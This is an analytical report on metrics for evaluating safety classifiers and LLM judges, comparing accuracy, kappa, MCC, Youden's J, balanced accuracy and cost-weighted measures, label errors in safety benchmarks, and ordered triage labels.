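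In 1991, Igor Kononenko and Ivan Bratko proposed an information score for classifiers that output probabilities. Let P be the prior probability of an item's true label and P′ the probability the classifier assigns to that label. If P′ is at least P, the classifier's score for the item is a gain of log₂(P′/P) bits. If P′ is lower, the score is a loss of log₂[(1 − P′)/(1 − P)] bits. The overall score is the average over all items, so a classifier that predicts the prevalence for every item scores exactly zero.

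Other rules that ignore the input do not score zero. On the invented set, always answering "safe" with certainty scores 0.122 bits per prompt, more than the classifier's 0.087 when its labels are also treated as certain. The score also discourages reporting accurate probabilities. If an item is unsafe with probability s and the classifier reports some r above π, the expected score is (2s − 1) × log₂(r/π). For the flagged prompts, s is 0.47, so correctly raising their reported probability from 0.10 to 0.47 lowers the expected score (derived here).

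Using log₂(P′/P) for every item, whether the probability rose or fell, removes this problem. With the calibrated scores, the classifier then gets 0.163 bits, or 35% of the 0.469 bits of uncertainty in the labels, and a rule that is certain but wrong on even one item gets minus infinity (computed here).

### Which rules score zero

The table compares the invented classifier with four rules that ignore the input. All values were computed for this report, and the values for the two guessing rules are expected values in a large set.

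| Measure | Classifier | Always "safe" | Always "unsafe" | Fair coin | Proportional guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Excess over majority | −0.10 | 0 | −8.0 | −4.0 | −0.80 |
| κ | 0.534 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.559 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy at 20% prevalence | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
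| Information score, labels as certain | 0.09 | 0.12 | −2.66 | −1.27 | −0.16 |

For constant rules the MCC formula gives 0/0, which the usual convention sets to zero.

κ, MCC and J are zero for every rule that ignores the input, and balanced accuracy is one half. The excess over majority is zero only for the majority baseline, so a positive value means that the classifier beats all such rules on accuracy. Accuracy at a stated prevalence has no fixed baseline value unless that prevalence is 50%.

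Different corrections can give different scores for the same results. For Llama Guard 3 on the 665 Taiwanese prompts, the excess over majority is 0.46, J is 0.54, κ is 0.61 and MCC is 0.63 (computed here from a published confusion matrix). An author could fairly describe any of these as accuracy corrected for label frequency.

### Why J matters when a judge measures a rate

Collot and colleagues argue for J, reported as balanced accuracy, because researchers use judges to compare how often different models break a policy. For this purpose, they want a measure that counts mistakes on both classes and stays the same if the mix of labels in the golden set changes or the positive and negative labels swap places.

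Let x be the true share of violations and y the share that the judge reports. The judge finds some true violations and wrongly flags some harmless responses, so

y = recall × x + FPR × (1 − x)

For two models whose true rates differ by Δx, the terms without x cancel and

Δy = (recall − FPR) × Δx = J × Δx

With the invented classifier as the judge, a model with a true rate of 10% gets a measured rate of 17%, and one with a true rate of 20% gets 24%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven. The relative difference shrinks more, because the second model breaks the policy twice as often but its measured rate is only 41% higher. A judge with a J of zero would give both models the same measured rate.

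The equation is correct, and it shows why F1 is a poor guide to choosing a judge for comparing models. But the judge with the highest J is not necessarily the best, because a measured gap also has sampling noise. Suppose judge A has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 25%, while judge B has a recall of 70% and no false positives. Both have a J of 0.70. If two models have true violation rates of 2% and 4% and each judge reads 2,000 responses from each model, the average measured gap is 1.4 points for both judges. The standard error of that gap is 1.4 points for judge A and 0.45 for judge B (computed here), so only judge B can reliably tell the models apart. When violations are rare, the false-positive rate matters more than J suggests, because false positives cause most of the noise.

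### Recovering the true rate

Solving the equation for x gives a way to correct a measured rate:

x = (y − FPR) / J

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. People label a small set of responses to estimate recall and the false-positive rate. If the invented classifier flags 24% of a model's responses, the corrected estimate is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20%.

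In their example, a judge that decides whether answers are correct accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. The raw score is then too high for a model whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for one above 75%. A model with no correct answers would get a raw score of 30%, and a perfect model would get 90% (computed here).

If J is zero, recall equals the false-positive rate and the measured rate is y = FPR whatever x is. The correction would divide by zero, and x cannot be recovered from the judge's labels, however many responses it judges. For example, a judge that always answers "safe" gives a measured rate of 0% both for a harmless model and for one that breaks the policy every time. If J is negative, the labels do carry information, and swapping them makes J positive.

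When J is small but positive, the correction works in principle and is very uncertain in practice. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + x² × recall(1 − recall)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of responses that the judge read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negative and positive items that people labelled. Halving J with the rest unchanged doubles the width of the interval.

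Suppose the judge reads 10,000 responses and flags 17%, and the 100 invented prompts are the only labelled data. The corrected rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 9 points (computed here). The uncertainty from the 10,000 responses alone would be about 1 point. About 82% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, even though its estimate uses 90 safe prompts and the recall estimate uses only 10 unsafe ones. When violations are rare, almost every response is safe and could be wrongly flagged, so a small error in the false-positive rate has a large effect on the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues therefore start with a small pilot set and use it to decide how many more labels to collect for each class.

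The corrected rate can also be negative. If the same judge flagged 8% of responses, fewer than we would expect for a harmless model given the judge's false-positive rate, the formula would give −2.9%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1.

Once x is known, the two error rates determine the other cells of the outcome table. At the estimated 20%, the invented classifier's expected accuracy is 88%, and calculating this doesn't require labeling the new responses. When only the class frequencies have changed, the method in *LEAP* does this for any number of classes by solving linear equations for every cell of the table.

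### The objections to κ

Collot and colleagues reject κ as a way to choose judges for two reasons. First, κ measures consistency between two labellers, whereas the goal is accuracy against known labels, so they consider a correction for chance irrelevant. Second, κ depends on prevalence and can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge does well on that class.

The table (computed for this report) shows the dependence on prevalence for a classifier with 80% recall and 90% specificity at four label mixes.

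| Prevalence of "unsafe" | Accuracy | Excess over majority | κ | MCC | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.899 | −9.10 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.890 | −0.10 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.850 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.810 | −0.90 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

Two recent validations show the same effect, with equal agreement but different values of κ. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports that a language-model judge agreed with a human annotator on 96% of 100 examples, with a κ of 0.92, which is the value 96% agreement gives when the labels are about evenly split (2 × 0.96 − 1). The citation pipeline was also right 96% of the time on its first check, but 88% of the citations were real, so its κ is lower, at 0.78 (computed here from the published counts).

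The reason is visible if κ is written in terms of J:

κ = 2π(1 − π) × J / [π(1 − f) + (1 − π)f]

Rarity alone does not make κ collapse, because κ equals J whenever the classifier flags as many items as are truly unsafe (f = π). κ falls in the table's top row because the classifier flags 10.7% of the items when 1% are unsafe, so more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. That matters to somebody who has to act on the flags, but not to somebody using a golden set to choose a judge when the set's 1% unsafe share is an accident of collection. For choosing a judge in that case, the objection of Collot and colleagues holds.

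Collot and colleagues' claim that chance is irrelevant is harder to accept, because J itself corrects for chance. It is balanced accuracy minus one half, divided by one half, the largest possible improvement over chance. Opitz also shows that κ equals J when the classes have equal prevalence. So Collot and colleagues reject κ computed on the test set's label mix, but recommend the value κ would have if the classes were balanced.

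κ also has a use that J lacks. It stays the same if the two labellers change places, so nobody has to decide which of them is right. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* the two human annotators had a κ of 0.94 with each other, and the judge had 0.92 with one and 0.90 with the other. The comparison suggests that the judge disagrees with people only slightly more than they disagree among themselves. For contested safety labels this may be more honest than treating one person's answers as the truth. A separate drawback, which Opitz proves, is that an additional error can sometimes raise κ.

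### The cost ratio inside balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, so each item in the smaller class counts for more. In the invented set, each of the 10 unsafe prompts moves the score by 5 points, and each of the 90 safe ones by about 0.56. Missing an unsafe prompt therefore counts as much as nine false alarms. In general, a miss counts as much as (1 − π)/π false alarms, where π is the prevalence of unsafe prompts in the test set.

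That ratio follows from the share of unsafe examples in the dataset, and nobody chose it to reflect the harm done by a miss. On Meta's judge-validation set, where 8.3% of examples are unsafe, a miss counts as much as 11 false alarms. On MaliciousSkillBench, where 77.1% of skills are malicious, wrongly flagging a harmless skill counts as much as missing 3.4 malicious ones, which is an odd weighting for a security scanner.

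The ratio matters most when a team tunes a threshold. If the scores are calibrated, flagging an item with score s raises balanced accuracy when s/π is larger than (1 − s)/(1 − π), that is, when s is above π. So the best threshold for balanced accuracy is the prevalence, π. For accuracy it is 0.5, and for F1 it is half the best achievable F1. At a prevalence of 1%, a team that maximises balanced accuracy flags every item with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) warns against comparing metrics only on fixed outcome tables, because tuning a threshold to a metric changes the table.

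Weighting the classes equally can also make the score noisier. The invented classifier's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, while its balanced accuracy has one of 6.5 points (computed here), because half of the balanced score depends on 10 prompts. This noise may be part of why *Absolute Evaluation Measures* calls balanced accuracy unsuitable for extremely uneven classes, though its stated reason is that the mean gives too much weight to the rare class. Collot and colleagues concede that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may still be wrong for a given purpose, such as when a safety team needs very high recall, and advise readers to inspect the outcome table as well.

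### When items within a class change

J is independent of prevalence only if the unsafe and safe items each stay as hard to recognise as before. If a classifier finds 95% of blatant violations and 50% of subtle ones, its recall is 80% on a golden set where two thirds of the violations are blatant. On a model whose violations are all subtle, its recall is 50%, even if the classifier and the number of violations are unchanged.

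The second check in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* suggests such a change. The published figures imply that in the first check the pipeline recognised all 44 real citations and 4 of the 6 fabricated ones. At those rates, its accuracy on the second check's label mix would have been about 85%, but it was 71.9% (computed here). Some of the gap may be chance, because six fabrications are too few to give a reliable estimate of recall on fabricated citations. However, the pipeline's verdicts that a citation was real also varied in quality, with 43 out of 45 correct when the judge had overruled the verifier and 12 out of 20 correct when the verifier had decided without the judge.

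For comparing models, the worst case is a judge whose error rates depend on which model wrote the response. Collot and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis and cite evidence that judges favour output from their own model family. Suppose two models both break a policy in 10% of responses, and the invented judge wrongly flags 10% of the first model's harmless responses but only 5% of the second's. The measured rates are 17% and 12.5%. Correcting both with the golden set's pooled false-positive rate of 10% gives 10% and 3.6% (computed here). The correction widens the false gap between the models from 4.5 points to 6.4, because it divides the gap by J.

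Reporting recall for each kind of failure makes such changes easier to see. The design of *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) pairs each log containing a planted fault with a correct counterpart. The main score is how well a judge tells the two apart, broken down by type of fault. Further tests are planned to check whether detection varies with potential harm and whether judges favour agents from their own model family.

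### Stating the prevalence and the costs

Flores and colleagues would have evaluators state what balanced accuracy leaves implicit. They write about medicine, where developers often train models on more balanced data than a clinic will see, and where a missed diagnosis and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Their net benefit, adjusted to a stated prevalence π′, comes to

net benefit = π′ × recall + (1 − π′) × specificity × c/(1 − c)

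when the classifier's labels stay fixed. Here c is the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good, so a miss counts as (1 − c)/c false alarms. If c is 0.5, the formula is accuracy at π′. If c equals π′, it ranks classifiers exactly as balanced accuracy does.

Suppose 2% of 1,000 prompts in use are unsafe and a team considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms. The invented classifier misses 4 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 98 safe ones, which is as bad as 4 × 20 + 98 = 178 false alarms. Always answering "safe" is as bad as 400 false alarms, and always answering "unsafe" produces 980. If a miss were only as bad as three false alarms, the classifier would do worse than always answering "safe", with the equivalent of 110 false alarms against 60. Its balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both cases.

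Flores and colleagues argue that a team that doesn't know the prevalence can usually name a lower and an upper bound. They average performance over the range between these bounds, with the weight spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100 has about half its weight on each side of one in 1,000. Like J, their method assumes that the mix of items within each class stays the same. They leave open how to handle uncertainty about the costs.

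Sometimes a team can choose using only bounds on prevalence, without averaging over its possible values. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the invented classifier has a lower expected loss than either constant rule at every prevalence from 0.7% to 18% (computed here). A team confident that its prevalence lies in that range can deploy the classifier without a more precise estimate.

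## Two judges, one test set, opposite rankings

Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy with an example of two judges that labelled the same 1,000 model responses, 83 of which were safety violations. Judge A found 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 of the 917 harmless responses. Judge B found 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The values for κ, MCC, the excess over majority and the two baselines are this report's own calculations.

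| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Always "safe" | Proportional guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.759 | 0.566 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Specificity | 0.855 | 0.925 | 1 | 0.917 |
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.848 |
| Excess over majority | −0.84 | −0.27 | 0 | −0.83 |
| F1, violations | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.681 | 0.707 | 0.478 | 0.500 |
| κ | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0 | 0 |
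| Youden's J | 0.614 | 0.491 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both judges are less accurate than always answering "safe", and judge A is also slightly less accurate than proportional guessing. Judge B has higher accuracy, F1, macro-F1 and κ, while judge A has higher J and balanced accuracy. Their MCCs are nearly equal.

κ and J both correct for label frequency, yet they put the judges in opposite orders. A's J is 25% higher than B's, but κ also divides by the disagreement expected by chance. A flags 19.6% of the responses and B only 11.6%, which makes that disagreement 37% higher for A, so A ends up with the lower κ. J's counterpart for the judge's answers, the other ingredient of MCC, is 23% higher for B and almost cancels A's lead in J.

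### How many false alarms a miss costs

Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better judge exactly when a miss is worse than four false alarms. Every metric in the table implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms, whether or not anyone chose that weight.

The exchange rate is one for accuracy and, as calculated earlier, about 11 (917/83) for balanced accuracy. For F1 and macro-F1 it depends on the outcomes so far, so we have to ask how much one more miss would lower the score compared with one more false alarm. For F1 on the violations, the ratio is

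(violations + FP) / TP = 2/F1 − 1

which is also the ratio implied by the rule of Lipton and colleagues that the best threshold is half the best F1. With P violations, N harmless responses, U = 2TP + FP + FN and S = 2TN + FP + FN, the ratio for macro-F1 is

[(P + FP)/U² + TN/S²] / [TP/U² + (N + FN)/S²]

Starting from judge A's results, one more miss would lower macro-F1 by 0.0030 and one more false alarm would lower it by 0.0011, a ratio of 2.7. The next table gives this ratio for each metric. Its last column shows how common violations would have to be in the golden set for A to score higher than the other judge, if both kept their error rates (all computed here).

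| Metric | False alarms per miss, at A | At B | Higher score | A scores higher above a prevalence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | B | 26.6% |
| Macro-F1 | 2.7 | 2.8 | B | 15.5% |
| κ | 3.1 | 2.9 | B | 14.5% |
| F1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | B | 11.5% |
| MCC | 4.8 | 3.5 | A, by 0.004 | 7.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 11.0 | 11.0 | A | 0% |

The metrics with a ratio below four rank B first, while balanced accuracy, with a ratio of 11, ranks A first. MCC's ratio is above four at A and below four at B, so it gives them nearly the same score.

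The same comparison can be made on a plot of recall against the false-positive rate. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, points with equal accuracy lie on a line with slope (1 − π)/π, which is 11 here. Points with equal J lie on a line with slope 1. The line from judge B to judge A has slope 0.193/0.070 = 2.8. Because this slope is greater than 1 but less than 11, judge A has higher J but lower accuracy than judge B.

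A team that can state a cost ratio can skip the metrics and add up the damage. The table counts it in false alarms.

| One miss is as bad as | Judge A | Judge B | Always "safe" | Always "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 153 | 105 | 83 | 917 |
| 2 | 173 | 141 | 166 | 917 |
| 4 | 213 | 213 | 332 | 917 |
| 10 | 333 | 429 | 830 | 917 |
| 50 | 1,133 | 1,869 | 4,150 | 917 |

Judge B does better than always answering "safe" when a miss is more than 69/47 = 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and judge A does when a miss is more than 133/63 = 2.1 times as bad. Always answering "safe" is the best option when this ratio is below 1.5, judge B is best from 1.5 to 4, judge A is best from 4 to 39, and flagging everything is best above 39.

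*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends dividing such a total by the lower of the two constant rules' totals, so that a score of 1 always means a system does no better than one that ignores its input. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, judge A scores 0.40 and judge B 0.52. One minus this score equals the excess over majority when a miss counts the same as a false alarm, and Youden's J when a miss counts 917/83 times as much (derived here). The two corrections therefore differ only in how heavily they weight a miss.

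Few teams can name an exact cost ratio, but a range may be enough. A team that puts the ratio between 5 and 20 can choose judge A without further calculation. A team whose range includes 4 has to weigh the ratios in it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests averaging over only the team's range, whereas the Brier score averages over all possible cost ratios.

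A comparison that weights misses against false alarms still needs the constant rules as baselines. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six older open models on balanced samples from seven safety benchmarks. He then worked out which model had the lowest weighted error at five prevalences, from 1% to 50%, and three weights for a miss, from 1 to 10 times that of a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B was best in nine of the fifteen combinations. OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items but raises few false alarms, was best in five where harm was rare, and Gemma-2-9B was best in one. In all six combinations where Qwen was not the best model, a constant rule would have had a lower weighted error than the model that was (computed here from the published rates). For example, with 10 harmful items in 1,000 and a miss counted as ten false alarms, OLMo's errors are equivalent to 151 false alarms, compared with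 100 for never flagging anything.

### Which judge ranks models better?

Collot and colleagues care about comparing models, not about how much harm individual errors do. They therefore simulated 100,000 scenarios to test how well each metric works for choosing a judge that ranks models correctly. Each scenario had five models, with true violation rates drawn uniformly from 1% to 50%, and three candidate judges, with recall and false-positive rate each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. They then used each metric to choose a judge based on the judges' results on a simulated golden set.

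| Metric used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when the golden set's size and prevalence varied. The order of the other metrics is less stable. When the number of responses per model varied, accuracy typically trailed balanced accuracy by more than ten points and F1 by only two to five. The sample sizes behind the main table are unclear, because the main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 golden items, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each.

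The simulated judges are unlike those a team would consider. If recall and the false-positive rate are independent and uniform, half of all judges flag harmless responses more often than violations, and such a judge tends to rank models backwards. Seven scenarios in eight contain at least one such judge, while fewer than one in twenty contain two judges with a J as high as judge B's (both figures computed here). Much of balanced accuracy's advantage may therefore come from avoiding terrible judges, which is little help in deciding how to choose between two decent ones.

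The simulation also left out MCC, which turns out to match the task more closely. Suppose two models have violation rates a small distance d apart, around a rate x, and the judge reads n responses from each. The measured gap is J × d on average. If the judge flags a share f of the responses, the standard error of the gap is about √[2f(1 − f)/n]. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives

J × d / √[2f(1 − f)/n] = MCC × d × √{n/[2x(1 − x)]}

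where MCC is the value the judge would have on a golden set with prevalence x (derived here). Everything to the right of MCC is the same for every judge. So the judge with the highest MCC at the models' own violation rate is the most likely to put them in the right order.

Judges A and B are practically equal for models that violate the policy in about 8% of responses. At that rate, 2,000 responses labelled by either judge are about as informative as 360 perfectly labelled ones. The gap relative to the judge's noise is 9% larger for A when the violation rate is around 25%, and 4% larger for B when it is around 2%. A has the advantage at most of the simulated rates, which range from 1% to 50%.

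The second real case from Collot and colleagues is a clearer problem for their argument. Judge A found 50 of 200 positive responses with 20 false alarms, and judge B found 40 with none. They call A the better judge because its balanced accuracy is 0.61 against 0.60. But B's MCC is 0.41 against A's 0.35, and B gives a larger measured gap between models, relative to noise, at every true rate from 1% to 50%. If two models have true rates of 15% and 25% and each judge reads 200 responses from each, B ranks them correctly about 85% of the time and A about 81% (computed here with a normal approximation). A's higher J preserves slightly more of the true gap, but the noise from its false alarms outweighs that advantage. With enough responses, the noise shrinks and both judges rank the models correctly, provided their error rates are the same for every model.

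### Is the difference larger than chance?

Judge A's lead in balanced accuracy on the safety set is 0.061. If the two judges' errors were independent, the standard error of that lead would be

½ × √[sum of recall(1 − recall)/83 + sum of specificity(1 − specificity)/917] = 0.037

with each sum running over the two judges. The 95% interval is then −0.01 to 0.13, so the lead could be chance. The 83 violations account for 96% of the variance, which means that adding harmless responses to the golden set would barely help. B's lead in accuracy, 0.048, has a standard error of only 0.015 and is well outside chance.

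The break-even cost ratio shows why the two results are consistent. We estimate it at four false alarms per miss, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 15 (computed here, assuming independent errors). Accuracy's ratio of 1 lies outside that interval, so we can be fairly sure that B is better if all errors count the same. Balanced accuracy's ratio of 11 lies inside it, so the ranking under that metric is less certain.

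These calculations ignore the fact that both judges labelled the same responses. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses this by counting only the responses on which exactly one judge was right. If the judges were equally good, each would be right on about half of those. Some violations are probably hard for both judges, and pairing removes the noise that comes from how many of them the golden set happens to contain.

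Without the item-level results, we can only put bounds on the paired test. If judge A found every violation that B found, A alone was right on 16 violations and B alone on none. If their catches overlap as little as possible, the split is 36 to 20. The p-value is about 0.00003 in the first case and just under 0.05 in the second, so A very probably does find more violations. The standard error of A's lead in balanced accuracy is between 0.022 and 0.044, depending on the overlap, which puts the lead between 1.4 and 2.8 standard errors. We computed all of these figures for this report.

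A bootstrap gives an interval for any metric, including ones such as macro-F1 that have no convenient formula. It draws responses at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeps both judges' labels on each response together, and recalculates the difference between their scores. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. When one class is rare, drawing violations and harmless responses separately is sensible because it gives every sample 83 violations. If several responses share a prompt, the bootstrap should draw prompts with all their responses, as Reynolds did. Hu used 2,000 bootstrap samples of items and published every model's decision on every item, so anyone can run a paired comparison on his data.

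The golden set would need about 230 violations, or roughly 2,800 responses at the same prevalence, to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.061 at the 5% significance level (computed here, again assuming independent errors).

### When the labels are wrong

Neither a paired test nor a bootstrap accounts for errors in the golden set, and a few such errors can change the result. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 labels were wrong, and that these were "violations" only judge A flagged that were really harmless. A would then have 53 true positives and 143 false alarms, while B would still have 47 and 69. Their balanced accuracies would be 0.786 and 0.785 (computed here), so A would lose almost all of its lead.

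*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its guard model, suggests that wrong labels are common in safety benchmarks. The developers checked 1,420 of the guard's apparent failures against the written policy they had used to generate its training data. They judged 731 to be benchmark errors, 648 to be real mistakes by the guard and 41 to be ambiguous. They considered 77% of the misses (prompts labelled harmful that the guard had passed) to be mislabelled, including "Tell me a joke about men", but only 3% of the false alarms (prompts labelled safe that it had flagged). These shares imply that they reviewed about 930 misses and 490 false alarms (computed here). Correcting the labels lowered the smaller guard's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

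The developers reviewed their own model's errors under their own policy, and their account of the review mentions neither independent reviewers nor blinding. They accepted nearly all the false alarms as real errors. But they reviewed only failures, so the review could only improve the guard's score. A prompt that both the benchmark and the guard wrongly treat as harmful counts as a success, so the developers never reviewed it.

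*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the corrected figures a conservative lower bound because its review did not cover every failure. That doesn't follow if some successes are mislabelled too. If a test set had 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled safe, and 5% of the harmful-labelled prompts that the guard flagged were really harmless, correcting those labels would add about 45 false alarms to the 43 already counted. After all the corrections, the false-positive rate would be 7.8%, against the 4.3% first reported (computed here; the 5% is invented). The paper instead reports a fall to 3.2%, and attributes it almost entirely to relabelled misses joining the safe prompts. That would require the safe pool to grow by a third, which is possible only if the original set had more than three harmful prompts for every safe one.

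A blind review of a different system attributed far fewer of the misses to wrong labels. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw only the request and the response re-examined 84 responses on which an automatic jailbreak detector disagreed with the first human label. They overturned the human label on 16 of the 74 apparent misses (22%) and 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms. The detector, the task and the original labels all differed from HaloGuard's, so blinding may not explain the gap. In *GLiGuard* (2026), developers also inspected their own guard's errors, but they found many debatable labels among the false alarms, the reverse of HaloGuard's pattern.

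Some of these "mislabels" are differences in policy. HaloGuard's policy covers requests for harmful help, so an insult aimed at the chatbot counts as safe, while ToxicChat, one of its seven test sets, labels toxicity. *CourtGuard* (2026), which audited ToxicChat, similarly attributes the changed labels mainly to mismatched objectives and messy real-world data rather than isolated annotator mistakes. A guard that labels correctly under its own policy can therefore still be the wrong choice for a team that wants to apply the benchmark's policy.

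Reviewing successes as well as failures avoids the one-sided correction. For *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 agent logs, two reviewers independently checked every log before release, and a third resolved their disagreements. They changed only 5 safe/unsafe labels but 165 finer ones, such as the source of the risk. Looking for disagreement among models that are not under test takes less human work. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three language models relabel 32,460 items from nine safety datasets. All three agreed on the label and the kind of harm for 20,133 items, and people decided the other 12,327. This method doesn't catch errors that all three models share.

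Reviewers also make mistakes, and their error rate can be measured with items whose labels are known. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, had an annotator check labels without knowing that some were deliberately wrong. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. The audit raised its estimate of the label error rate to compensate, though it based this correction on only 14 wrong labels. It also tried to estimate the label error rate from the flags of two automatic judges, but on one dataset they caught 1 of 14 wrong labels. Their J was only 0.06, which made the estimate unstable.

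A review meant only to choose between two judges can be much smaller than the golden set. When both judges give a response the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so correcting the reference label doesn't change the difference in their total costs at any fixed cost ratio. Judges A and B disagreed on between 80 and 258 of the 1,000 responses in the Meta set (computed here from the published counts). To compare the judges' costs, reviewers would need to relabel only those responses, without seeing either judge's answers. Balanced accuracy would still shift slightly if any of the other labels were wrong, because its cost ratio depends on the number of violations.

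## Triage labels: several ordered classes and unequal errors

With two labels, a team only has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Triage needs a finer scale, usually ordered levels such as routine, urgent and emergent (needing emergency care). It sorts cases by urgency so that a limited number of people deal with the most pressing ones first. Staff time can be very scarce. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier research showing that large organisations can have up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them.

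Triage errors differ in size and direction. Calling an emergency "routine" is worse than calling it "urgent". Rating a case too low (under-triage) can leave someone without help, while rating it too high (over-triage) uses staff time.

### What the constant rules score

Four measures take the order of the levels or the direction of the errors into account:

- The under-triage rate is the share of all cases that a system rates lower than the reference does. The over-triage rate is the share that it rates higher.
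- Emergency recall is the share of true emergencies that a system puts in the top level.
- Expected cost is the average cost per case, once a team has set a cost for every combination of true and predicted level.
- Quadratic-weighted κ is a version of Cohen's κ in which an error counts by the square of its distance, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

The formula for the last one is

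weighted κ = 1 − D/Dₑ

where D is the mean squared distance between the system's levels and the reference levels, and Dₑ is what that distance would be if the two were independent but kept their label frequencies. A constant answer is always independent of the true level, so D equals Dₑ and weighted κ is zero.

The table gives the scores of the three constant rules on 201 eye complaints, of which 112 are routine, 47 urgent and 42 emergent. In the last row, the penalty is one unit per level of over-triage and three per level of under-triage. All values were computed for this report.

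| Measure | Always "routine" | Always "urgent" | Always "emergent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.7% | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic-weighted κ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency recall | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Under-triage rate | 44.3% | 20.9% | 0% |
| Over-triage rate | 0% | 55.7% | 79.1% |
| Cost per case | 1.96 | 1.18 | 1.35 |

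A classifier that always answers "emergent" has perfect emergency recall and no under-triage, but it saves no work because every case goes to the front of the queue. A low under-triage rate therefore means little unless the over-triage rate or some measure of workload is reported with it.

The constant rule with the lowest total penalty in the table is "urgent", which is neither the most common label nor the most cautious one. If each level of under-triage is penalized m times as heavily as each level of over-triage, the best constant answer is the lowest level that has at least m/(m + 1) of the cases at or below it (derived here). For the eye complaints, this level is "routine" when m is below 1.26, "urgent" when m is between 1.26 and 3.79, and "emergent" when m is higher. A majority-label baseline can therefore be far too easy to beat on total penalty.

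Weighted κ accounts for the order of the levels but not the direction of an error. Suppose one system's only mistakes on the eye complaints are calling 21 of the 42 emergencies "urgent", and another's only mistakes are calling 21 urgent cases "emergent". The first misses half the emergencies and has a weighted κ of 0.91, while the second misses none and has a weighted κ of 0.93 (both computed here).

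### A model trained on shuffled labels

The eye complaints come from *Guideline-as-Oracle*, in which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to act as a telephone triage nurse. They turned guidance from the American Academy of Ophthalmology into a table of 70 rules and used it to label 3,000 synthetic conversations. They tested the model on simulated callers based on 201 patients' Reddit posts, so it had to ask the right questions before it could answer.

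As a control, they also shuffled the labels across the training conversations, keeping the texts and label frequencies the same, and trained the model again. It classified all 201 cases as "routine". Its accuracy was 55.7%, the same as the majority baseline's, with a macro-F1 of 0.24, a balanced accuracy of one third, and an emergency recall of zero.

| System | Agreement with reference | Emergencies found (of 42) |
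|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.1% | 27 |
| Trained model | 74.1% | 29 |
| Trained model, second training run | 73.1% | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6% | 17 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.1% | 32 |
| Same model before training | 61.7% | 4 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 55.7% | 0 |

Before training, the model beat the majority baseline by six points but missed 38 of the 42 emergencies. Training added 25 correct answers, all of them emergencies (computed here). The published figures omit recall for the other two levels, but they imply balanced accuracy between 0.42 and 0.58 before training and between 0.62 and 0.78 after (computed here). DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 differ by one case in agreement but by 15 in emergencies found.

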